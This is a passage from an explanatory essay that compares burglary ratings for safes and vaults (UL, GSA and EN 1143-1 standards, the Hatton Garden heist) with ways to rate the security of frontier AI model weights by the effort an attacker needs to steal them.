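# Rating the security of frontier AI model weights by attacker effort, as vaults are rated

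## What does a vault rating promise, and why want one for AI models?

A burglary rating is a grade for how much attack a safe or vault withstood in a test. A standard sets who attacks, which tools they may use and how long they have. Testers then try to break in, and the safe earns the grade if they fail. Buyers and insurers rely on these grades because few people can judge a steel door by looking at it. In the last few years, security researchers have begun to grade AI companies in a roughly similar way. These companies have to guard a file, because a trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and anyone who copies the numbers has the model. Whether the method used to test safes suits such a file depends first on what a safe's rating means.

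TL-15 is one of ten classes that the American testing company UL (2009) listed for burglary-resistant safes. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled attackers work on the door with tools such as grinding points, devices that apply pressure, and drills up to half an inch in diameter. They have 15 minutes of net working time, counted only while a tool is in use, to open the door or make a hole of six square inches. A round hole of that size is a little under three inches across, and most people would struggle to get a hand through it.

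The label therefore means only that a particular team, using particular tools, did not get in within the test time. It doesn't show how much longer the safe would have held. It also doesn't cover attacks with a cutting torch, which belong to other, tougher classes. The time also depends on the kind of entry. For a single class of government vault door, NAVFAC, the US Navy's facilities command, lists longer times against intruders who take more care to leave no trace: 10 minutes for forced entry, 30 minutes for covert entry and 20 hours for surreptitious entry.

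*Attacker effort* is all the time, people, skill, tools, money and access that an attack requires. An *effort rating* is a grade for how much of this effort a product or an organisation withstood, or how much its assessors expect it to withstand.

### Why a finite delay protects anything

Every safe can be broken into eventually. A safe is useful because it delays a thief, which gives someone time to come. A fifteen-minute delay therefore does little to protect a jeweller's stock in an empty building with no alarm.

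*Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, divides protection into detection, delay and response. The slides describe delay as "effective only after detection is accomplished". An undetected intruder can spend all night on a lock, so delay before the alarm doesn't help the defender. In later slides, Sandia National Laboratories (2024) wrote the rule as *T*<sub>G</sub> < *T*<sub>R</sub>, where *T*<sub>G</sub> is the time the guards take to reach the target and *T*<sub>R</sub> is the delay the intruder still faces when the alarm goes off.

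Suppose a vault resists for 30 minutes. Burglars start work at minute 0, an alarm sounds at minute 2, and guards arrive at minute 15. When the alarm sounds, the vault can hold for another 28 minutes, and the guards need only 13 to arrive, so they find the burglars halfway through the wall.

In general, the guards arrive in time if *a* + *r* < *D*, where *a* is the minute the alarm sounds, *r* is how many minutes the guards take to arrive, and *D* is how many minutes the vault resists. A change in any one of these numbers can make the guards too late, as when the wall resists for only 14 minutes, the alarm doesn't sound until minute 18, or the guards take 29 minutes to arrive.

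If whoever receives the original vault's alarm at minute 2 ignores it, the burglars get through at minute 30. A wall twice as strong would delay them until minute 60, but nobody would have come by then either.

(One detail works in the owner's favour. A rating counts only tool time, while guards travel by an ordinary clock. Against burglars no better equipped than the testers, 30 rated minutes should last somewhat longer than half an hour.)

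A real site has more than one barrier, and the delays add up. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US defence design manual, gives an example. An intruder climbs a fence in 8 to 10 seconds, crosses open ground at 10 feet per second, which takes a minute, breaks into the building in one to two minutes, gets through a hardened interior door in two to four minutes, and then works inside the room for three minutes. Using the middle of each range, the total is 8 minutes 39 seconds.

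Only the part of that total that comes after the first alarm helps the defender. With a working sensor on the fence, nearly all of it counts. If the first alarm comes from a motion detector in the last room, three minutes are left. Guards five minutes away would arrive in time with the fence sensor but too late with the motion detector, even though the walls and doors are the same. The American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* therefore gives the rule of thumb that the delays from the first point of detection onward should add up to the guards' response time. Sandia's inequality is slightly stricter because it requires the delay to exceed the response time.

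An alarm is also useful only if somebody believes it. Sandia's 2024 slides include the formula "no assessment = no detection", because a sensor only cues an operator, who has to look and decide whether there is a threat. Frequent false alarms make that decision worse. At Easter 2024, Los Angeles police dismissed an alarm at a cash depot as false after more than a dozen similar calls from the same address in a year, and thieves took around $20 million.

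### Hatton Garden, Easter 2015

The best-known case of a strong vault with no response to an attack is that of the Hatton Garden Safe Deposit company, in London's jewellery district. Its basement vault held 996 boxes, about 500 of them rented, mostly by small independent jewellers. According to the judge (Kinch (2016), in *Sentencing remarks of HHJ Kinch*), the premises had locked outer doors, an intruder alarm linked to a monitoring company, an airlock with sliding metal gates at each end, a formidable combination door and CCTV, but no one staffed the building at night.

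The staff locked up on Thursday 2 April for the long weekend. That night the gang got in, disabled the lift, climbed down its shaft to the basement, cut alarm wires and forced their way into the airlock. They bypassed the vault door by using a specialist drill to make three overlapping holes in the wall, which was about half a metre of concrete. The holes formed a gap that some of them could squeeze through.

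The alarm reached the monitoring company, which rang the owner's family and alerted the police shortly after midnight. HuffPost UK's *Hatton Garden Guard Arrived At Site During Heist* gives the trial evidence on what happened next. The company's security guard arrived at 1.15am and found no police, although the monitoring company had told the owner's son, Alok Bavishi, that officers were on the scene. The guard checked the front doors and the fire escape and reported that the building looked secure. Bavishi remembered an insect or something similar setting off the alarm a few years before, and he thought this was probably another false alarm. Company policy barred guards from going in without police. The burglars were downstairs and stayed until about 8am.

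They left with nothing because the pump they had brought to push over the heavy cabinets behind the wall failed. One of the ringleaders gave up, but the others bought another pump, came back on Saturday night and ransacked 73 boxes. Staff discovered the burglary on Tuesday, and Kinch put the loss at just under £14 million.

The defenders had plenty of time to satisfy the rule *a* + *r* < *D*. More than seven hours after the alarm, the gang still had not reached a single box, and they needed a second night to do it. The concrete and the cabinets provided far more delay than any guard force would normally ask for, but nobody used it to stop the gang.

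The Metropolitan Police accepted part of the blame. Commander Peter Spindler spoke of a failure of "systems and processes" (Allen, 2015, *‘Systems failure’ in Hatton Garden raid*). The force apologised and said that its normal procedures would have sent officers, but that the guard had seen no more than officers would have seen (Channel 4 News, 2015). That is a fair point, because the building looked shut from the street and no bell was ringing, so a prompt patrol that tried the front door and drove off would have changed nothing. But the guard stayed outside because no police were there, and their arrival would have removed that reason.

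The jewellers would have learned very little about any of this from a time rating on the vault door, because the gang went round the door. They appear to have had keys to the outer doors, door codes, security PINs and detailed knowledge of the layout, none of which is covered by a test of the door. In its 2010 slides, Sandia calls for "balanced protection", meaning comparable protection along every path an intruder might take, which a label on one component cannot provide.

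### When the valuable is a file

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a huge store of other numbers, and calculates a prediction of what comes next. The stored numbers are the *model weights*, and training adjusts them over enormous quantities of data until the predictions are good. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect the weights and called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, because they hold the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

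A thief skips all that. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into) and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

A thief can also use the copy without supervision. Developers of closed models let customers send requests through an interface, where the developer can refuse some of them and watch for abuse. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone may download and then run, inspect or fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose). Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do the same with them.

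Police can recover stolen gold even when they respond too late to protect the vault. In the Hatton Garden case, detectives followed the gang for weeks, arrested them as they met to divide the haul, and recovered perhaps a third of its value. Stolen weights can't be recovered in this way. *Exfiltration*, the copying of data out of an organisation without permission, leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. If the police find the thief's disk, they can't show that it held the only stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. For weights, then, the inequality has to hold before enough of the file has left the building.

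The file's size does offer some protection, a little like the mass of valuables in a vault. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, another think-tank study, points out that frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as an engineer could with an idea, and moving them out unnoticed is harder than moving a small secret.

### What an outsider can see

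The jewellers of Hatton Garden relied on a vault that, in Kinch's words, "certainly appeared secure". Some had no insurance of their own, and the vault company did not insure the boxes. The company decided how guards should respond to an alarm, but its tenants bore most of the loss from the burglary. AI developers similarly make security decisions that affect everybody else. IAPS argues that private firms do not bear all the harm from a breach, which includes harm to national security, and so will probably spend too little on preventing one.

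Outsiders have little information for checking how well AI companies protect their model weights. The larger developers publish safety frameworks, which tie a model's capabilities to the precautions the company says it will take. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities, but the newsletter ailabwatch found no details in it that would make the plans credible. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found no security standard specific to AI data centres. Most AI companies had no duty to report incidents, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder was acting alone.

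Even specialists may be judging a company's security from outside. According to a December 2026 report, security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Anthropic then objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

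Some of this secrecy is legitimate. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about the threats they expect and the defences they have built, and Sandia does not publish its own design details. A vault label avoids this problem because the buyer learns the result of the test attack without learning where the hard plate sits behind the lock. IAPS wants a standard for data centres partly so that a company could give investors, insurers and customers a credible signal of how secure it is. However, thieves would learn just as much from a poor grade.

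### Checklists and effort ratings

An older way to grade a safe is to measure its steel, without any attack. *SAFE BURGLARY RATINGS EXPLAINED*, a locksmith's guide, describes the B and C classes that the American insurance industry established. A class C safe has a steel door at least an inch thick and a body at least half an inch thick; class B covers anything thinner.

That is a checklist, a record of which protective measures exist. It is cheap, two inspectors will usually agree, and the result does not depend on how clever the testers are. UL uses one alongside its timed attack. Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* lists what a TL-15 safe must have besides surviving the test, including an approved lock, walls equivalent to an inch of steel, and a weight of at least 750 pounds or instructions for anchoring it.

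Hatton Garden shows the weakness of checklists. The vault would have ticked every box for a remotely monitored alarm, CCTV (it had two systems), an airlock, a combination door and a thick wall. A record of the effort it took to rob the place would show that a small team with a drill, a pump, keys, codes and good inside knowledge needed two nights and met no one. Only the record of effort would have helped a jeweller decide where to keep his stock.

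Developers tend to describe their own security as a checklist of encryption, access controls, monitoring and staff vetting. RAND complained in 2024 that companies and outsiders had no shared understanding of how such measures translate into actual security. One answer is an effort rating, which for model weights might record that a team of a given size and skill, starting with a given kind of access, worked for a given number of weeks without getting the weights out.

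It is far from obvious that anyone can honestly make such a claim about model weights. In the test behind a TL-15 label, two people attack a safe's door with tools, and the safe they test is much the same as those sold. Someone stealing weights may work from another continent and wait months between steps. The thief may also be an employee with authorised access, or a government with tools that no test laboratory has. And a safe's owner can supply the alarm and guards separately, whereas in a data centre the same software may both slow intruders and detect them. It is therefore unclear which parts of the vault method would work for a file.

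## How do American standards rate a safe by attackers, tools and minutes?

The TL-15 label belongs to UL 687, the American standard for burglary-resistant safes. Two testers attack a sample safe with tools from a fixed list until they get in or run out of time, and the name of each class describes the attack. *TL* stands for resistance to tools, *TRTL* for resistance to tools and cutting torches, and *TXTL* for resistance to tools, torches and explosives. The number is the time limit in minutes. *X6* at the end means that the testers may attack any of the six sides, rather than only the door and front face.

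ULSE, the part of UL that writes standards, lists ten classes of safe in its *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005). One is a deposit safe, which takes in money through a slot. The other nine are listed below, and for all of them opening the door also counts as entry.

| Class | Means of attack | Surfaces attacked | Net working time | Hole that counts as entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | hand and electric tools | door and front face | 15 minutes | 6 square inches |
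| TL-30 | hand and electric tools | door and front face | 30 minutes | 6 square inches |
| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | hand and electric tools | all six sides | 15 or 30 minutes | 6 square inches |
| TRTL-30 | tools and cutting torches | door and front face | 30 minutes | 2 square inches |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | tools and cutting torches | all six sides | 15, 30 or 60 minutes | 2 square inches |
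| TXTL-60X6 | tools, torches and explosives | all six sides | 60 minutes | 2 square inches |

The retailer Dean Safe lists hand tools, picks, portable electric tools, abrasive cutting wheels and power saws for the TL classes, in addition to drills, grinding points and pressure devices. The TL-30 test differs from the TL-15 test mainly in lasting longer, and American Security Safes describes the two as nearly identical.

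The X6 suffix matters because a burglar who can walk round a safe, or tip it onto its face, will attack the weakest side. Matt Blaze's *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) explains that safes set into walls and floors often have hard barrier material only at the door, because the surrounding masonry should keep attackers away from the other sides. A free-standing safe lacks that protection, and American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* gives five minutes as the limit for an attack on the body of a TL-15, a third of the 15 minutes on its label.

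Only the TXTL-60X6 rating covers explosives. Safe and Vault Store puts the amount at eight ounces of nitroglycerin. In UL's *Personal Safe Sales on the Rise* (2008), a UL manager confirmed that the company may use nitroglycerin, wrenches, power saws and crowbars on commercial safes.

The size of the hole defines what the testers have to achieve. A round hole of two square inches is about 1.6 inches across, too small for a hand but large enough for a hooked wire or a handful of loose stones. The torch classes are therefore harder for a safe to pass, because the testers have an easier goal as well as stronger tools. A test on model weights would need a similar threshold, presumably a quantity of data that the attackers must get out.

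### Fifteen minutes on UL's clock

Because net working time leaves out pauses, the clock stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit, as Dean Safe explains.

Suppose two burglars need ten spells of drilling to get through a door. Each spell lasts 90 seconds, and between spells they take two minutes to clear the hole and change the bit. UL would record only the 15 minutes of drilling, but with the nine pauses the burglars would spend 33 minutes at the door, not counting the time to carry in their equipment and find a socket.

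The testers also work in much better conditions than a burglar. According to American Security Safes, they receive the safe's drawings and specifications and have about 20 minutes to plan. They have good light and a power supply, and they don't have to worry about noise. Blaze illustrates the difference with a government container that is rated at zero minutes against forced attack but may take an hour or longer to open in the field.

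Blaze treats ratings as guidelines for comparing one safe with another, and as rough minimums only as long as tools don't improve. He warns against reading a rating as a guaranteed minimum, because a new tool or technique could cut the time well below it. A rating isn't a useful maximum either, since real burglars will rarely match laboratory conditions. UL partly accounts for new tools and techniques by retesting vault panels. Vault Structures, a manufacturer, reports that each class needs a new test every seven years.

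UL's testers are specialists. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Underwriters Labs* (2009) profiled one of them, Frank Mullozzi, an expert lock picker and safecracker who had just opened a safe with a cutting torch. UL usually gives the TL-15 tests to the same group of engineers, according to Safe and Vault Store, which should make results more consistent across safes. The class name covers only tools, surfaces and minutes, so buyers have to trust that the testers are skilled.

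### Gun safes and vault doors

Household gun safes have a lighter standard, UL 1037, and a humbler name, *residential security container* (RSC). UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three levels:

- At level one, a single technician attacks for five minutes with common hand tools. Safe and Vault Store gives the limits as hammers of three pounds and tools 18 inches long.
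- At level two, two technicians have ten minutes and may use carbide drills and pressure devices. They try to make a hole of six square inches.
- At level three, the attack again lasts ten minutes, but with the most advanced set of tools, and a hole of more than two square inches is a failure.

A container that weighs less than 750 pounds may also have to survive a drop, unless it comes with hardware and clear instructions for mounting it.

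Level two comes close to TL-15. American Security Safes lists half-inch drills, grinding points, eight-pound hammers and five-foot pry bars for level two, so the main differences are that the TL-15 test lasts five minutes longer and has rules on how the safe must be built. Level one is a much weaker test, with half the minutes and half the attackers of level two, and far worse tools. A buyer can tell that level two is better than level one but not by how much, because the American system has no way to convert a heavier hammer into minutes. The resistance units in the European standard are meant to do this.

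UL rates vaults under a separate standard, UL 608. UL Standards & Engagement's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* defines four classes by net working time: 15 minutes for Class M, 30 minutes for Class 1, one hour for Class 2 and two hours for Class 3. Testers may combine mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches. The standard excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning metal bar that cuts at very high temperature, so even a Class 3 rating doesn't indicate how long a vault would resist a lance.

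UL 608 covers panels for floors, walls and ceilings as well as doors. An owner can therefore buy the same class for every surface, so that burglars who go through the wall, as at Hatton Garden, face a tested barrier. The same four classes apply to vault ventilators and ventilating ports, according to the scope text that Lasting Safe reproduces, so that the opening for air does not weaken the vault.

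### Opening the lock instead

A TL-15 safe may have quite an ordinary lock. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, it may use a combination lock from Group 2, Group 1 or Group 1R of another standard, UL 768. The choice of group makes a large difference to anyone who wants to open the safe quietly.

A mechanical combination lock contains a set of notched wheels and opens when the notches line up. Manufacturing always leaves small irregularities in the parts, which give someone turning the dial clues about the wheels' positions. In *manipulation*, a safecracker dials trial combinations, interprets these clues, and gradually works out the right numbers. The lock then opens normally and shows no damage.

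UL 768 grades locks by how well they resist this. According to Blaze, Group 2 locks give only moderate resistance and are secure against people who are not experts. Locks in the newer Group 2M should hold off an expert for up to two hours, and Group 1 locks for at least 20 hours. Group 1R adds resistance to attackers who use radiation to look inside the lock. UL does not require these locks to withstand force, since the safe around them is meant to protect them from it.

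Lockwiki's *UL 768* adds that UL may bring in outside lock experts, and that the 20 hours may be one person working for 20 hours or two for ten. The conversion is a little odd because a lock has only one dial, so two people can't work on it at the same time as they could when drilling.

Blaze found that the great majority of commercial safes have Group 2 or unrated locks. One person who has practised manipulation may therefore be able to open a safe without damaging it, even if it would resist two professionals with power saws for half an hour, and the TL rating does not indicate this weakness.

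The same standard also shows how a figure in a specification can flatter a lock. UL requires a Group 2 lock to have at least a million combinations, and a dial with 100 marks and a three-number combination does give 100 × 100 × 100. But UL also allows the user to miss each number by up to 1.25 marks either way, so each mark is not really a separate position. Blaze counts only about 40 positions that the mechanism can tell apart, and the last number can usually fall on only about 80% of the dial. That leaves

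40 × 40 × 32 = 51,200

combinations. If the owner also follows one manufacturer's advice on choosing a "good" combination, only 22,330 remain, less than 2.5% of the million. A motor attached to the dial can try every combination on most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend. The European standards body CEN asks for at least 80,000 usable combinations in a comparable lock, a lower number than UL's but a more honest one.

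### Three kinds of entry

The US government stores classified papers in cabinets and vaults that the General Services Administration (GSA), its purchasing agency, has approved. GSA rates them separately for three kinds of entry, according to the evidence that the intruder leaves. For a Class 5-V vault door, GSA's *Door, Vault, Security* (2000) sets these requirements:

| Kind of entry | Evidence left behind | Tools in the test | Required resistance |
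|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | obvious in normal use | hand tools without power | 10 man-minutes |
| Covert | damage that a repair can hide from users, but not from a qualified inspector | up to 70 kg in two bags, including commercial drills and a small propane torch | 30 man-minutes |
| Surreptitious | nothing that a user or a qualified inspector would detect | any tools up to 70 kg | 20 man-hours |

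A burglar who pries the door open makes a forced entry. If he drills a small hole, opens the lock, then fills the hole and paints over it, the entry is covert. If he manipulates the lock or examines it with radiation, the entry is surreptitious.

GSA times testers more strictly than UL does. The clock starts when they pick up their equipment to approach the door, and it keeps running while they change or repair tools. It stops only for rest and safety precautions. GSA also counts in man-minutes. If one man-minute is one person working for one minute, the two burglars in the example above, who drilled for 15 of their 33 minutes at the door, used 66 man-minutes. Two testers would use up the 10 man-minutes for forced entry in five minutes. The Defense Department's tables list man-minutes as plain minutes, so the protection may look longer than it is.

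The 20 man-hours required for surreptitious entry is 120 times the 10 man-minutes for forced entry and 40 times the 30 man-minutes for covert entry. These are minimums, and a particular door may exceed them. Testers may bring anything they can carry to a surreptitious attack, but only unpowered tools to a forced one. GSA's 10 minutes therefore can't be compared directly with the 15 minutes of a TL-15, whose door has to resist electric drills.

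For GSA containers from before October 1990, "surreptitious" entry still included "covert" entry, and the ratings were only 20 or 30 minutes, according to DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*. One rating covered both the burglar who drills and repaints and the one who leaves no trace, so it could be no higher than the time for the faster method.

### Why papers and rifles need different cabinets

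The government buys different cabinets for different contents. In the DoD Lock Program's table of current classes, Class 6 cabinets, the usual choice for classified documents, are rated for 30 minutes against covert entry and 20 hours against surreptitious entry. They have no forced-entry requirement, so a thief with a crowbar might get through in moments. Class 5-W cabinets, for weapons, are rated only for forced entry, at 10 minutes. According to GSA, they carry a label warning that they are not for national security information.

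This makes sense given what each thief wants. A rifle thief has to take the rifles away, so the owner will notice the theft however neatly the thief opened the cabinet. A spy can photograph a document and put it back. If the spy damages the cabinet, the owner knows that the secret is out and can change the codes, move the agents or cancel the plan. Without any trace of a break-in, the owner keeps relying on a secret that an enemy has read. Blaze writes that, for confidential material, discovering a successful attack promptly can be almost as important as preventing it.

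Model weights are more like a document than a rifle, because a thief can copy them without the developer noticing. The figure of 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry is therefore the closest precedent in American safe ratings for rating weight security. It measures how much work an attacker must do to get the contents without the owner noticing.

The 20-hour figure also has to be read differently from a time against forced entry, because no guards are coming for an intruder nobody has noticed, and the hours need not be consecutive. Blaze points out that many locks can be manipulated over several separate sessions. A night cleaner who is alone in the office for an hour each night could put in the full 20 man-hours in four working weeks. The rating helps the owner only if someone is likely to catch the cleaner at the dial on one of those 20 nights, so the owner has to plan patrols and combination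 changes around the figure.

Forced entry matters more for model weights than for documents. A government that learns of a theft can often make the stolen document less useful, but a developer can't change what a copied model is able to do. A noisy theft that ends before anyone responds would therefore be nearly as bad as a silent one. The Class 6 rating doesn't cover forced entry, which is reasonable for documents but would be a serious fault in a rating for weights.

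GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* already applies the same 20 man-hours, 30 man-minutes and 10 man-minutes to cabinets that hold computers. The DoD Lock Program's *Federal Specifications and Qualified Products Lists (QPL)* dates the current version to June 2020. The rating covers attackers who are physically at the cabinet, but not those who reach the computer through a network.

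### When GSA withdraws a rating

A manufacturer can lose GSA approval. GSA keeps testing approved vault doors and removes a door from its list of qualified products if testers find a way to break in under the specification's rules. Manufacturers may not alter an approved design without permission. In 2017, according to the DoD Lock Program, GSA delisted the maker Fedsafes after its Class 5 cabinets gave inconsistent results in repeated tests. Cabinets already in use kept their approval, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for the delisting.

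The government is phasing out its approval of containers and doors from before 1989, but some vault doors of a type first made in 1963 may remain in service until October 2035.

GSA's requirements are public, but some of its testing methods are not. GSA reserves the right to use undisclosed test standards, and it shares special techniques only with suppliers and officials who need to know them. Manufacturers pay for the tests but may not watch. If a door fails, they may examine it, and GSA tells them as much about the failure as it considers safe. The label still gives all the times, along with a warning that the protection "applies only to the door and not to the vault proper".

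### Exact about tools, vague about people

Blaze thought computer security could learn from the threat models for safes, which he found far more sophisticated than those for computers, and he admired their precision about what an attacker could do. Most of that precision concerns equipment. For covert entry, GSA limits drills to 5,000 revolutions per minute, levers to 762 millimetres and each tool bag to 0.042 cubic metres. It allows no more than two people to work at once and requires that they have enough time to study the design.

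A more general standard, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), defines a threat by the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack. UL and GSA regulate the tools closely and keep the teams small, but the sophistication of their test attacks depends largely on the testers they employ.

Not grading attackers by skill probably does little harm when rating a steel door. The time needed depends much on the hardness of the metal and the power of the drill, and a brilliant burglar with a half-inch drill can't be many times faster than a competent one. Skill matters more in manipulating a combination lock, which takes hardly any equipment. Blaze calls the attacker's familiarity and practice the most important variable, so UL 768 has to distinguish experts from everyone else, but it doesn't distinguish a good local locksmith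 from the best team an intelligence service could assemble. Stealing a file over a network depends on skill in much the same way, since capable attackers can write their own tools and a 70-kilogram limit on tools would not constrain them.

The tests also don't cover people who are authorized to open the safe. GSA's testers may study the construction drawings for as long as they reasonably need, but they must find the combination themselves. The 20 man-hours on a Class 5-V door's label therefore don't apply to an employee who knows the combination and can simply dial it, copy a document and lock up again.

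## How does the European standard turn an attack into a number?

EN 1143-1, the European standard for safes and strongrooms, scores the time and tools used in a burglary test on a common scale, which the American classes lack. Testers break into a safe, multiply their working minutes by a factor for how conspicuous their tools are, and add points for how hard those tools are to get, carry and use. The total determines the safe's grade. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition in full, and CEN revised the tool lists in 2019.

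### Resistance units

The total is in *resistance units* (RU). One RU corresponds to one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. The lowest coefficient in the 2012 lists is 5, for the least conspicuous tools, so a minute's work with a screwdriver counts as 5 RU.

The *tool coefficient* is the number of units that each working minute adds. It represents noise, smoke, fumes and anything else that makes detection more likely. The *basic value* is a fixed number of units for each tool. It represents how hard the tool is to obtain, bring to the site and operate there, and the knowledge and experience needed to use it well.

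The formula for the resistance value *V* is

*V* = (*t* × *c*) + *B*

where *t* is the total working time in minutes, *c* is the highest coefficient of any tool in the attack, and *B* is the sum of the basic values. Testers round the result up to a whole number.

| Tool category | Coefficient (RU per minute) | Example | Basic value of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | small screwdriver | 0 |
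| B | 7.5 | electric hammer under 800 watts | 11 |
| C | 10 | building hammer up to 1,350 watts | 25 |
| D | 15 | thermal cutter using up to 750 litres of oxygen a minute | 42 |
| S | 35 | industrial core drill up to 11,000 watts | 245 |

The highest coefficient applies to every minute of the attack. If burglars use a category D cutter for one minute and a screwdriver for nine, each of the ten minutes counts as 15 RU. This makes some sense, because a neighbour who hears the cutter may call the police, which would end the work with the screwdriver too.

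Drill bits, discs and chisels have their own basic values, from 1 RU for a simple chisel to 140 RU for a metre-long diamond core drill. A team that wears out ten carbide-tipped bits at 3 RU each adds 30 RU to the score, whereas UL's clock stops while the testers change a bit.

For each grade, a safe has to reach one minimum score for partial access and another for complete access. *Partial access* means a hole big enough for a test block such as a cylinder 125 millimetres across, which would let a hand through. *Complete access* means a hole big enough for a cylinder 350 millimetres across, or a door that the testers have removed or opened wide. For strongrooms, only complete access counts.

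| Grade | Partial access (RU) | Complete access (RU) | Minimum locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | one, class A |
| I | 30 | 50 | one, class A |
| II | 50 | 80 | one, class A |
| III | 80 | 120 | one, class B |
| IV | 120 | 180 | two, class B |
| V | 180 | 270 | two, class B |
| VI | 270 | 400 | two, class C |
| VII | 400 | 600 | two, class C |
| VIII | 550 | 825 | two, class C |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 | two, class C |
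| X | 900 | 1,350 | two, class C |

Grades XI to XIII exist only for strongrooms and their doors, and require 2,000, 3,000 and 4,500 RU.

### Why a faster attack can score higher

Suppose two testers break open a safe's door with a category C building hammer in eight working minutes. Leaving out the chisel, which would add only a few units, they score

8 × 10 + 25 = 105 RU.

That is enough for grade II, which requires 80 RU for complete access, but not for grade III, which requires 120.

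They then attack an identical safe with the same hammer and a category D thermal cutter. They have to take turns, because the rules forbid using an electric tool and a thermal tool at the same time, but they get in after four minutes. The score is

4 × 15 + 25 + 42 = 127 RU.

The second attack takes half as long and scores higher. On its own it would put the safe in grade III, but the lower score determines the grade, so the safe is grade II. The second attack would score below 105 RU only if the cutter reduced the total time to about two and a half minutes.

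A grade therefore reflects the attack that scores the fewest resistance units, which may not be the quickest. If an owner plans for guards to arrive within seven minutes because the safe resisted the hammer for eight, burglars with a cutter would empty it before the guards arrived.

Under the formula, the same grade can correspond to very different attack times, depending on the tools. If a safe only just reaches grade III's 120 RU against every attack, an attacker using category A tools with no basic value would need 24 minutes to open it. Opening it would take 9.5 minutes with the building hammer, 5.2 with the thermal cutter, and about 3.5 with both. A UL label is easier to compare with the guards' travel time, because it gives minutes directly.

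The coefficients do relate to guards, however. In the inequality *a* + *r* < *D*, a noisy tool reduces *D*, the time the safe resists, but it may also reduce *a*, the time before someone raises the alarm. EN 1143-1 effectively assumes that these effects partly cancel out. They don't when nobody is around to hear the tool, as at Hatton Garden, where the noise of the drill added little to the gang's risk.

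Quiet work adds few units to the score, so a safe that is easy to open quietly gets a low grade. A developer would want a test of its defences to give a low grade too if its model weights were easy to copy silently.

### Where the coefficients come from

*Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a white paper from the European Security Systems Association (ESSA), calls this approach the "risk concept". The paper contrasts it with standards that rate safes by time alone, which count a minute with a screwdriver the same as a minute with a heavy tool that may set off the alarm. Standards based on a list of permitted tools give the same result for a door that someone can dismantle with one Allen key and a door that takes a hammer, wedges, a crowbar, a hacksaw and a drill.

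ESSA compared more than 50 burglary standards and found that countries writing completely new ones in the last 40 years usually chose the risk concept. ESSA considers this approach the closest to a real burglary.

It also concedes that the numbers are subjective. A committee has to agree on a value for every tool, which takes compromise and slows down revisions, and it has to recheck the values every few years because the risks change. The coefficients in EN 1143-1 come from a committee's judgment, not from burglary records. The committee decided that a minute with an industrial core drill should count seven times as much as a minute with a screwdriver, and a different committee might have chosen five or ten. Any score that adds up unlike things has the same problem, including the one that the Common Criteria use for computer products.

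Customers also need an explanation. Most people can picture 30 minutes, but very few could say what 180 resistance units are.

### The rules of the attack

A test team has a leader, operatives who carry out the attack, and a timekeeper who only times and records it. The manufacturer must give the team drawings showing the locks, bolts, joints and any areas of special protective material. The team then chooses the tools and plan of attack it thinks most likely to produce the lowest resistance value. It may make exploratory attacks first.

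Because the testers must look for the lowest value, the test is much more demanding than a demonstration. For a free-standing safe, they must make at least one attack for partial access and one for complete access. They must also attack any other part they can reasonably expect to be weaker, such as the area around an existing hole. The attacks have no fixed time limit. The testers continue each one until they get in or can learn nothing more from it about the grade, for example because its score has already passed that of an earlier attack.

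The sample must include any optional feature that could weaken the safe. The testers remove or switch off any optional feature that could raise the score, such as a time lock.

The standard also allows only two people to work on the safe at once, and they may not use two electric tools together. They may strike no more than 250 blows with two-handed hammers in one attack. The timekeeper assigns a fixed time to each of these blows, so swinging faster doesn't reduce the recorded time. A direct blow from a lighter hammer counts as one second, and a blow from a heavier one through a chisel counts as four.

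For most other tools, the clock starts when the tool touches the safe and stops when it leaves. It keeps running during short, unavoidable breaks in contact and while the testers free a stuck tool, but stops while they clear debris or inspect the damage.

The testers are not allowed to pick the lock or manipulate it without damage. Locks have their own standard, EN 1300, which BSI's *Secure storage units* describes as a scheme for grading them by resistance to burglary and unauthorised opening. As the grade table shows, a higher grade of safe needs better locks and more of them. This is an improvement on the American system, in which a TL-15 safe may have quite an ordinary lock.

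Like a TL rating, however, the number of resistance units doesn't cover manipulation. It also doesn't cover copied keys, and Irish police warn, in advice reproduced by Certified Safes Ireland, that safe keys are easy to copy. For weights, the equivalent attacks would be stealing passwords and misusing access, and a useful rating could hardly leave those out.

### How much depends on the testers

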